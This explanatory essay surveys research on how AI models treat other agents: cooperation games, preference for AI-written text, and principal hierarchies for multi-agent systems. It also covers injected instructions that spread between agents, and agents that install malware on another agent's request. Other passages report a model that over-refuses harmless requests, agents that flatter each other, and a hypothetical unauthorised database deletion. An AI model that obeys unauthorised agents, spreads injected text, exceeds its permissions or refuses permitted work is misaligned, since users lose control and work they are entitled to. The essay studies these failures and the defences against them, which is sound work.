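Forecasts and goodwill both matter in a public goods game, which Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used to test whether models cooperate differently when they think they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. A player who contributes *C* to a total of *T* therefore ends the round with

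(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2.

Suppose one player puts in 8 points and the other 2. The pot of 10 grows to 16 and each takes 8. The first player finishes with 2 + 8 = 10 points and the second with 8 + 8 = 16. If both put in everything, each finishes with 16, and if neither puts in anything, each keeps 10. Each contributed point returns only 0.8 of a point to the player who gives it, so a selfish player does best by giving nothing, although both do better if both give.

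Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. The instructions told each model to prioritise the common good, to maximise its own points or simply to play. In some games the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent", and in others it called the opponent by the model's own name. That name was false in this first study, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Claude. Each combination of instructions ran for 100 games.

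The effect of naming the partner depended on the instructions. When both players were asked to serve the common good, all four models gave less to a supposed copy of themselves than to an unnamed AI, by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round. When both were asked to be selfish, all four gave the supposed copy more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points a round.

A selfish player has a reason to give if it expects a copy to match its choice, because it gets 16 if both give and 10 if both refuse. That does not explain why players meant to be generous gave less. Long and Teplica suspect that models reason from what they know of their own abilities, since some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning skills. Such remarks were rare, though, and the researchers remain unsure.

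The results also changed with the wording. A second study rephrased the prompts and no longer asked for reasoning or restated the rules and the opponent's identity every round. The largest difference between the two labels fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. A selfish GPT-4o facing a neutral partner had given 2.15 points more to its supposed copy in the first study, but gave 0.45 fewer in the second. The reminders may have contributed to the larger differences in the first study. Claude Sonnet 4's responses mentioned them in a few rounds of that study, and in one game included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder".

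In a third study, four real copies of one model played 50 games together under each condition. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to serve the common good, it gave up to 2.5 points more if the other players were labelled with its own name, the opposite of what it had done in the two-player games. No single rule about whether models trust or distrust themselves fits all three studies. None of the studies labelled the partner as human, a condition Long and Teplica suggest adding, so the effect of the model's own name cannot be compared with that of a human label.

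### A taste for text that models wrote

Outside the laboratory, humans and AIs are often unlabelled, and a model sees only what its counterpart has written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer an offer when a model has described it. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by humans, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend. Each choice was between two descriptions of the same item, shown in both orders.

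To test whether models choose the AI's text because it is better, Laurito and colleagues had research assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written what. Models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, compared with 36% for the humans. The gap was smaller for abstracts (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and it vanished for film summaries by GPT-3.5 (56% against 57%). The product result is large enough to take seriously, but the human baseline comes from 13 people, six for each kind of text, who could also say they had no preference.

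A critic suggested that the models might simply be responding to effective writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that they define the bias as how much more models prefer AI text than people do. They accept that models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than to the author's identity. Style would still be a poor reason to think a product better, and the human seller would still lose the sale.

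Preferring AI writing in general is also different from preferring one's own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the original experiment. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could produce a difference this large, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of reassigning which model's text counted as each model's own, and 17 gave a difference at least as large.

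An own-model preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of two or three points might not have. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, though anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Żatuchin's survey of later work suggests that any preference models have for their own text is still uneven. Yang and colleagues compared 20 model judges in 2026 and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Chae and colleagues, also in 2026, found that labelling text "self" was enough to shift judges' scores, whether or not the judge could have recognised its own writing.

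### Recognising a copy without a label

A model can act on a label just by reading it, but recognising another AI from its conversation is a separate ability. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure one form of this ability. A model talks to an unknown partner and then decides whether it was another instance of the same model or a different model instructed to imitate it. The two are equally likely, so guessing would be right half the time. If Claude identified its partner correctly in 60 of 100 conversations, it would have an advantage of 10 percentage points over chance. The imitator passes the test if it keeps this advantage close to zero.

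Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the test on nine models. Models that ranked higher on ordinary benchmarks tended to do better in these imitation games. The models looked for familiar habits of style, and they also set each other problems in science and logic more often than human judges do in the usual Turing test. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook Gemini 3.1 Pro for another Claude. Claude had asked whether Gemini was exaggerating its "Claude-ness", and when Gemini admitted that it was performing, Claude found the admission convincingly reflective.

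This recognition test is hard because the partner is actively trying to deceive. A model that fails it might still notice a stranger that makes no effort to hide. The model is also told to look for a copy, which agents at work have no particular reason to do. Telling Claude from Gemini is also a different task from telling an AI from a person.

Long and Teplica cite conflicting earlier findings on whether models recognise their own output. One team found that models could pick out their own summaries, while another found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. Long and Teplica's own game shows that a model can change its behaviour without such recognition. The players saw only point totals, so GPT-4o could not have worked out that its supposed copy was Claude, but its contributions still changed.

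### Humans and models that have to agree on names

How partners communicate may also affect how they work together, even if neither knows whether the other is human or AI. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, using tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner describes a figure and the other tries to pick it out of ten. They swap roles after every turn and see whether each choice was right. Each figure comes up five times over 50 turns, so a pair can settle on a name such as "the ice skater" and reuse it.

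Each pair was two people, a person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. The instructions said only "partner". The researchers measured accuracy, length, and how much wording a pair kept from one description of a figure to the next. They calculated the last by dividing the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. "Leaning ice skater" and "ice skater leaning left" share three of four distinct words, so they score 0.75.

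| Pair | Correct choices, start to end | Words per description, start to end | Shared wording at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | down to about 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure |

Copies of GPT-5 understood each other poorly at first, but they soon agreed on long geometric descriptions and rarely made mistakes after that. People preferred short comparisons. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. After a success, GPT-5 tended to keep its wording with another GPT-5, but it showed no such tendency with a person. Its partners weren't labelled as human or AI, so the difference must have come from the person's messages or choices, though GPT-5 may not have recognised that its partner was a person.

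In the exit survey, 83% of the people who had played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who had played with a person. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a new prompt with instructions to use short comparisons and shorten them over time. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. The human-AI pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well behind pairs of people. The researchers suggest that people and models may interpret the figures themselves differently.

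Another 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, which Jones and colleagues discuss, also found that mixed pairs failed to form conventions. Pairs of AIs in that study failed too and became less accurate over time. The partners kept fixed roles and described pictures of baskets, so GPT-5's success with its own copies may depend on the task or on taking turns.

### More cooperation with AIs, or less

Most models that were given a label for their partner behaved differently depending on the label, but the direction of the change varied. GPT-4o-mini was fairer to pupils described as human. The models in Kim's study expected AIs to play more rationally than people. In Long and Teplica's study, whether models gave more or less to a supposed copy of themselves depended on their instructions and the number of players. Even without labels, models chose AI-written product descriptions far more often than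 people did.

Some of these results are compatible because a model can think a person deserves fair treatment and also expect that person to play less well. In a public goods game, those two attitudes could have opposite effects on how much the model contributes. The model has less reason to contribute if it expects an AI partner to play the selfish equilibrium, and more if it expects the AI to mirror its own choice. A difference in contributions alone would not show whether the model cared more about one partner or just predicted that partner's moves differently.

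The evidence that models generally favour AIs over humans is therefore weak. Of these label experiments, only Kim's directly swapped humans for AIs, and nobody's welfare depended on the guesses. The evidence that models protect humans from group bias is stronger within its own experiment, but it comes from one small, two-year-old model. A better test would run the public goods game on current models with partners labelled as a person, an AI and a copy, and have each model predict its partner's contribution before making its own. If a model expected the same contribution from a person and an AI but still gave one of them more, the difference would more likely be due to its regard for the partner.

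## Instructions that come from another agent

The labels in those games changed how generous or careful a model was, but no player could give another an order. Agents at work often send each other instructions, and the recipient has to decide whether the sender has the right to give them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The text dates from January 2026, when the company overhauled an earlier document (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so the rules are evidence only of what the developers want.

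### Who counts as a principal

Anthropic ranks Claude's principals by how much Claude should generally trust them: Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users. An AI can be an operator or a user, because those roles depend on what a party does in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. When Claude orchestrates sub-agents, it is the operator or user for each of them.

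A Claude sub-agent should therefore treat its assignment roughly as an employee treats a manager's request. It can follow a reasonable instruction without being told the reason, but should give the sender less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases.

The sub-agent does not have this authority over the orchestrator. The orchestrator should treat the sub-agent's result as information, even if it contains an instruction. If a sub-agent tests some code and replies, "All tests pass, so publish the release now," the orchestrator learns that the tests reportedly passed and that the sub-agent recommends publishing. Whether to publish still depends on what the user asked for. The same rule covers tool results, documents and messages from agents that are not principals. Claude should be courteous to such agents if they are courteous, but it does not have to obey them.

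OpenAI starts from the ranking of roles described earlier. It puts its own fixed rules above every role. Its guidelines rank below user messages, and context can override them. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority. An instruction in any of these counts only if someone with authority has delegated the decision, for example by telling the model to follow the steps in a file.

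An orchestrator's assignment would therefore have a user's authority if the software delivered it as a user message. But OpenAI limits what the orchestrator can pass on. The model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. If the model delegates work, it must make sure that its sub-agents, and their sub-agents, keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

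| Message | Anthropic's rules for Claude | OpenAI's *Model Spec* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An orchestrator's assignment to a sub-agent | An instruction from a principal | Authority depends on the role in which it arrives, and the user's agreed scope still applies |
| A sub-agent's result | Information | No authority if it arrives as tool output |
| A tool result or document | Information | No authority unless someone higher has delegated it |
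| A peer agent's message | Information, which Claude need not obey | No authority as tool output or quoted text; if its origin is unclear, ask the user before doing anything costly |

The OpenAI rules above come from the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated it on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities. None concerns authority between agents, though OpenAI also made a few small changes that it does not describe. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still places the ranking above, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, at the core of the document.

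### When a peer says that the user approved

Suppose a company has two agents working as peers. The clean-up agent's job is to reduce storage costs, and its tools let it delete databases. The migration agent is moving customer records to a new system. It tells the clean-up agent that the user has approved deleting the old customer database.

Under Anthropic's rules, the migration agent is not a principal here, so the clean-up agent should treat its message as information to weigh against its own instructions. If the user has already told the clean-up agent to delete the old database once the migration agent reports that the records have moved, the clean-up agent has the user's permission and needs only that report. If the user asked only for a list of possible savings, the migration agent's message does not give the clean-up agent permission to delete the database.

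OpenAI's rules lead to the same answer for different reasons. If deletion is outside the agreed scope, only the original user or developer can approve it, even when it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also tells the model to ask before any potentially harmful action when it is unclear where an instruction came from, and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. The clean-up agent could make a backup or do other work while it waits for an answer.

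Both sets of rules treat the message as a report because an approval is a decision by someone entitled to make it. The migration agent's message is only evidence of that decision, and it can be wrong even if nobody lied. The user may have approved deleting a test copy, or approved the deletion on condition that a backup existed, or have since reconsidered. The migration agent may have heard about the approval from a third agent. The software may have recorded an approval that nobody gave, as Claude Code does when it approves a teammate's plan without review. If a claim of approval counted as approval, any agent could acquire the user's authority by making the claim.

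The report still has some value, and how much the agent should rely on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose such reports are accurate 95% of the time, a mistaken deletion takes 100 hours to repair, and asking the user takes five minutes. Acting on the report would then lose five hours on average, so the agent should ask. If the message were about renaming a temporary file, and a mistake took one minute to undo, acting on it would lose only three seconds on average, and asking would waste time.

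The case is harder if the migration agent is the clean-up agent's orchestrator. Under Anthropic's rules, the sender is now a principal, so "delete the database" is an instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, the orchestrator cannot pass on a permission it never received. But the clean-up agent may see only its assignment, so it often cannot tell whether the orchestrator has exceeded its authority. Anthropic acknowledges that roles in these systems can be ambiguous, asks Claude to use its judgment, and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

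When a user tells a model to follow instructions from another source, that permission does not cover every instruction the source might contain. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on an internal web page, but the page includes steps that would weaken the company's security. Although the user delegated the decision, the model should stop and ask, because the user almost certainly did not have those steps in mind.

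### The same harmful request from three sources

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow harmful instructions more readily when they come from another agent. Agents received a request to install malicious software on the computer they were running on. The request came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved while answering a harmless question, or from another agent. The agent should refuse in all three cases.

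The paper's figures changed a great deal between its first version and its latest one.

| Source of the request | Models that complied, first version (17 models) | Models that complied at least once, latest version (18 models) | Share of all requests that succeeded, latest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 82% |

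In the latest version, each model received six variants of the request from each source and counted as vulnerable if any variant worked. This measure rises quickly with the number of variants. If each variant had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of six would work would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The last column avoids this by counting each combination of model and variant separately, 108 for each source, from the detailed results that Lupinacci and colleagues publish.

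The first version gave a much clearer result than the latest one. In the first, twice as many models complied with another agent as with a user, and documents fell in between. In the latest, almost every model complied with every source at least once, and documents were less effective than users. Models still complied with agents most often, but across all requests the rate was only about eight percentage points higher than for users.

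The models differed widely around that average. The three that refused users most often were all much more compliant with agents. Meta's Llama 4 refused all six requests from the user but carried out four of the six from another agent. Claude Sonnet 4 went from carrying out one to four, and Claude Opus 4 from two to five. Five other models complied slightly less often with agents, but they had obeyed the user every time, so their compliance could not have risen. With only six requests per source, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, the more cautious models seem to have learned a caution towards users that did not fully carry over to agents.

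Lupinacci and colleagues go further, arguing that models judge an instruction by its source rather than its content because safety training has concentrated on dealings between humans and AIs. Their experiment cannot show this, because the model's standing instructions also changed with the source of the request. They described the model as a technical assistant that handles user requests when the request came from a user, but said it would be "invoked by other agents to complete specific operations" when the request came from an agent. The second version implied that carrying out other agents' requests was the model's job.

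Lupinacci and colleagues call the sending agent a peer, but in this set-up it is closer to an orchestrator, and under Anthropic's rules it would be a principal. Some of the extra compliance may be obedience to a legitimate superior, taken much too far, rather than trust in AIs in general. This fits the idea that training on delegated work teaches models to defer, although the standing instructions alone could also have produced the extra compliance.

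Some failures have causes other than mistakes about the sender. Several models recognised a user's request as malicious and carried it out anyway. Telling them more clearly who sent it would probably not have helped.

A better experiment would keep the standing instructions and the request's wording and position the same, and change only whether the request was labeled as coming from a user, an orchestrator or a peer. It would also need harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe, and newer models. The paper's models date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to the models on sale in late 2026.

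### Bosses and subordinates

Another study varied the counterpart's rank but not its type. According to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, researchers had language models talk to each other as managers and employees, or as head teachers and teachers. They generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges with each of six models, including versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, and presented the results at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

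The researchers looked for four patterns that occur in human conversations. Two concern judgment: whether an agent puts a speaker's status above the facts, and whether it complies with harmful requests. The other two concern style. People of higher status say "we" and "our" more often, and people of lower status tend to match the other person's wording.

All four patterns appeared, though some were slight. Compared with the higher-ranked agents, the lower-ranked ones were easier to persuade, complied more with harmful requests, used fewer plural pronouns, and copied more of their partner's language. Science News reports the direction of these differences but not their size. Some of the harmful requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the result does not imply that an AI employee would install malicious software for an AI manager.

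Greater obedience could come from training on delegated work or from imitating how subordinates behave in human writing. The findings on style make imitation seem more likely, because no developer has an obvious reason to reward a sub-agent for saying "we" less often. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, also thinks the models "are simply copying" what happens in real conversations.

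Under the developers' rules, a sub-agent should show some deference to its orchestrator, because the orchestrator has the right to assign work. That right does not extend to deciding what is true, so a sub-agent that finds an error in its orchestrator's figures should say so rather than adopt the error out of respect. The researchers recommend that developers test for these effects and add safeguards. One simple precaution might be to avoid giving agents titles such as "junior analyst" where the job does not need them, though the study does not show how much difference a title alone would make.

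Sub-agents may also influence the orchestrators that direct them. Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist at University College London who was not involved in the study, points out that matching a higher-status person's words can help someone of lower status persuade them. He would like to see whether agents can do the same. If they can, an orchestrator could find a sub-agent's recommendation more convincing than the evidence warrants.

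Every boss in the study was an AI, so the results don't show whether models obey an AI boss more than a human one. Science News also doesn't mention any pairs of equals. Adding a human manager and an equal-ranked colleague who make the same requests would show how much of the effect comes from rank and how much comes from dealing with an AI.

### Instructions that spread

In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text it is reading for an instruction. The planted text can also get the agent to repeat it to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that such text could spread through a group of agents. In most of the paper's scenarios, text that spread itself did more damage, such as stealing data and disrupting the system, than text that did not.

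Whether such text keeps spreading depends on how many others each agent writes to and how easily each is fooled. Suppose every agent writes to four others, and each of those obeys the planted text 30% of the time. One affected agent then affects 1.2 more on average, and the text will tend to spread until there are no new agents left to affect. If each agent obeys only 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.8 and the spread will usually die out. A modest improvement in each agent can therefore make a large difference to the group. A model that looks fairly safe when tested alone may also not be safe in a group where every agent writes to all the others.

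Lee and Tiwari also found that social simulations and games were vulnerable, especially if agents could retrieve unsecured memories. They tested mostly simple arrangements of agents. Early trials suggested that Claude had similar weaknesses, but it was too expensive to test fully. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, the work also found that more powerful models carried out the attacks more effectively, presumably because they were better at following all instructions.

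These results are two years old and are most useful as an early demonstration that an attacker can reach one agent through another. Agents can also receive unauthorised instructions without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents accepted assignments from a coordinator that nobody had authorised.

### Marking where a message came from

The simplest remedy is for the software to label every message with its sender. Lee and Tiwari tagged messages from agents, which cut the spread considerably when combined with other defences. Lupinacci and colleagues note that tagging alone was not enough. Claude Code's sender names and consent notices serve a similar purpose.

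The software has to add the label, because an agent can write anything in the message itself, including a false name. Even if the label is correct, the model may give it less weight than the style of the text, as Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest. The label also does not show who made the decision. In the database example, the clean-up agent would know for certain that the migration agent had sent the message, but it would have learned nothing about whether the user had approved.

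A model can also react too strongly to labels. If it learns that text from agents never has authority, it may refuse its own assignment when it works as a sub-agent. When most requests are legitimate, even a modest rate of false alarms can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests between agents are harmful, and that a cautious model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It stops nine harmful requests and about 50 legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if the nine would have destroyed customer data, but not if they would only have wasted a few minutes. Developers should therefore report how many legitimate instructions a defence blocks, as well as how many attacks it stops.

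### Permissions that shrink with each delegation

Limits on what an agent can do still hold when the model misjudges a message. For example, a user might allow an orchestrator to read, change and delete records, and the orchestrator might allow a sub-agent only to read them. The sub-agent then cannot delete anything, however convincing the request. OpenAI's rule that sub-agents keep to the same scope prevents permissions from growing with each delegation but does not require them to shrink, and in OpenAI's multi-agent feature every agent has the same tools. A developer who wants sub-agents to have fewer permissions has to set that up separately.

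Lupinacci and colleagues tested the effect of limited tools on three models. When the agent receiving a harmful request from another agent had a tool that could do only one simple job, none of the models carried out the request. The receiving agent took the one piece of information that the tool needed and ignored the rest. The same tool did not stop harmful requests from a user or a document. When the researchers replaced it with a tool that had more options, all three models carried out the request from the other agent as well. The name and stated purpose of a tool are therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends on everything the tool can be made to do.

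Shrinking permissions also do little about requests between peers. In the database example, the migration agent may not have permission to delete anything, but it can ask the clean-up agent, which does. The software could prevent this by allowing a requested action only if both agents have permission for it. The clean-up agent could then delete databases for its own work but not at the migration agent's request. This would also block some useful cooperation, since agents often ask each other for help because their permissions differ.

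Tight limits also slow down ordinary work. A sub-agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs to change a file has to ask its orchestrator for permission, and the orchestrator may have to ask the user. Developers who tire of this are likely to grant broad permissions in advance, which removes the protection.

Lupinacci and colleagues propose putting a separate program between the agent and its tools. It would inspect each command using fixed rules before the command ran, with stricter checks for more powerful commands. They have not yet built and tested it. It could catch malicious software without relying on a model's judgment. It would be less useful for protecting the database, because the command to delete it looks the same whether or not the user approved the deletion.

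### Asking a person

The most direct way to find out whether the user approved is to ask the user. The question has to reach them through a channel no other agent can write to. Otherwise the clean-up agent might send its question to the migration agent and get the same report again.

But people have limited time and attention. If 40 agents each ask ten questions a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than three hours a day answering. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. The agent would then have formal approval for actions the user hadn't checked. The agents would also have to wait whenever the user was asleep or in a meeting, which would remove much of the benefit of running them.

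It therefore makes sense for agents to save questions for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, and to make more actions reversible. A clean-up agent that moves the old database to an archive for 30 days can act on a peer's report with much less risk, because the user has a month to notice a mistake, although the database takes up storage for those 30 days.

Another option is to record approvals so that agents need not relay them to each other. OpenAI suggests keeping the agreed scope in a structured record that the platform can check and enforce, with fields for the tools the agent may use, the maximum cost and the latest time it may act. Software could record a single approval in the same way. When the user approved the deletion, it would store the name of the database, any conditions and an expiry date. The migration agent could tell the clean-up agent where to find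 the record, and the clean-up agent would check it directly.

This would solve the problem of relayed approval for decisions the user has already made. It would not help with situations the user had not foreseen, and a broad entry such as "delete whatever is no longer needed" would leave the agents to decide what was still needed. The record would also need protection from the agents, since an agent that could edit it could approve its own requests.

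## Models that talk to each other with no human in the conversation

In tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model with no person in the conversation and no assigned task. It told them little more than "You have complete freedom". Anthropic described what followed in the model's May 2025 system card, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a new model.

In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or blank space in place of words. One example ends with a folded-hands emoji, "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]".

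Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points and then stays in. The card gives these counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns each:

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Conversations in which it appeared | Most uses in one conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
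| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| spiral emoji | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

The words appeared in nearly every conversation, so the pattern does not depend on a few odd ones. The spiral's average of 15 per conversation is misleading, though, because one of the 200 conversations contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual language or the silence.

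The drift also occurred when the model had been given a task. Claude Opus 4 reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which gave it a harmful role. In one test, it began by planning a covert network and ended by writing short lines of Buddhist verse. Developers learn little about a model's behaviour from a test that drifts like this.

### Newer models end up elsewhere

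Later Claude models behave differently. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using variations on one open-ended instruction.

| Model | Most common topic | End state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
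| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Anthropic reports that the bliss state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. The conversations still lost direction. Some pairs invented a small task or question at the start, but usually dropped it within a few turns and then either tried to say goodbye or repeated themselves.

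*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) seems to contradict Anthropic. In five 60-message conversations per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual bliss within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, since a state that never occurs in 200 conversations should rarely turn up in five. The definitions probably matter more. Anthropic describes the state as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also count calm, meditative language. They also used Sonnet 4.5 itself as the judge and gave a different opening instruction. Anthropic's later models have clearly lost the older style, but it is less certain that they have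 all lost the underlying drift.

The drift did not make the models more willing to do harm. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation before a set of harmful requests, every model with room to improve gave more safe responses. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. Grok 4.3 became overcautious and refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

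### How a small tendency could grow

Copies of a model may make similar choices even on separate tasks, but in a conversation each copy's reply also becomes the other's prompt. Suppose the model tends to answer warmth with a little more warmth. If the first message is slightly warm, the second copy's reply will be warmer, and the first copy's next reply warmer still. A human partner would sooner or later change the subject, object to something or leave, but two copies with no task have no reason to.

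Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* introduces the idea with games of Chinese whispers played with AI art, in which each picture is based on the last. The games usually end in grotesque caricatures. A bias too small to notice in one picture can build up over the series.

A simple recurrence shows how fast this can happen. Let *x* be the share of sentences in a message that express wonder or gratitude, and suppose that it grows by a fixed fraction *g* with each message:

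*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 + *g*)*x*ₙ, which gives *x*ₙ = *x*₀(1 + *g*)ⁿ.

If the trait's share starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each message, it is only about 2% after seven messages. It reaches 17% after 30 and 97% after 48, and then must level off. If a person brings the conversation back to work after every fifth message, halving the share each time, the share falls by about 20% from one interruption to the next and the trait fades. If the person joins in only after every tenth message, the share still grows by about 30% between interruptions. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why conversations that stop early may never show the drift.

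Steady amplification could produce an attractor, but so could a process in which each model has a resting level for a trait and every message moves the conversation part of the way towards it. The two can be distinguished in a transcript by how much the trait changes with each message. Under amplification the changes grow until the trait nears its ceiling, but with a resting level they shrink from the start.

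In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and asked for their views after each turn. When two copies of a model talked without being assigned sides, their views settled at a level typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Their style also settled. Ko and Geiping converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar messages lie close together. Conversations began in a shared region and ended in a separate region for each model.

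When different models talked, they influenced each other unequally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards where its partner ended up when that partner talked to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Anthropic found the same habit in its open-ended tests, where the conversation itself was Haiku 4.5's main topic half the time. Adding a different model to a group may therefore bring in new habits without balancing out the old ones.

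### Where the tendency comes from

Amplification explains how a small tendency becomes a large one, but not why Claude Opus 4 tended towards gratitude and mysticism. One possible cause is the character Anthropic trained into it. A warm model that is curious about its own nature has an obvious subject to discuss with a copy of itself. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train for the bliss state, but that state could still be a side effect of traits it did train for.

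Agreeableness could also be responsible. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and models often learn to agree with and flatter whoever they are talking to. Two such models would praise each other whatever the subject. The tendency may also come from the training text, which contains plenty of spiritual dialogue and many stories in which machines wonder whether they are conscious.

The conversations changed much more between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 than the stock of human writing did, which is evidence that training text is not the full explanation. The state also appeared in models from three other developers, which counts against a cause specific to Claude's character. Agreeableness is compatible with both findings, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect Sanskrit.

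Researchers could separate these accounts by running the same conversations on an open model at each stage of its training. If the drift is already there before the model learns to be an assistant, the source is more likely the text it was first trained on. If the drift appears only after training on human ratings, the source is more likely agreeableness. A simpler test would be to tell one copy to disagree politely, which should stop mutual praise from escalating but wouldn't necessarily stop two curious models from discussing consciousness. Researchers also need to vary the content of the opening instruction, not just its wording, because a model told that it is completely free may take that as a cue to reflect on its own nature.

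### The shop agent and its CEO

A similar drift occurred in a real shop run by an agent called Claudius in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment's second phase, in which the company gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. The two reported to each other in their own channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

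Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement. According to the messages, the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes.

Unlike the copies of Claude Opus 4, these agents never quite left their subject. They kept listing revenue, sales regions and documents, while the praise around the figures grew absurd. Mutual agreement explains this more easily than an interest in consciousness does, although the word "eternal" appears in both cases. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 in this phase, but does not say which was running that night.

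The same agreeableness probably made Cash a weak manager. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. A third agent, whose separate job was making merchandise, was more useful. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the night-time conversations, so the tendency was not hard to control once somebody noticed it.

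### Moltbook

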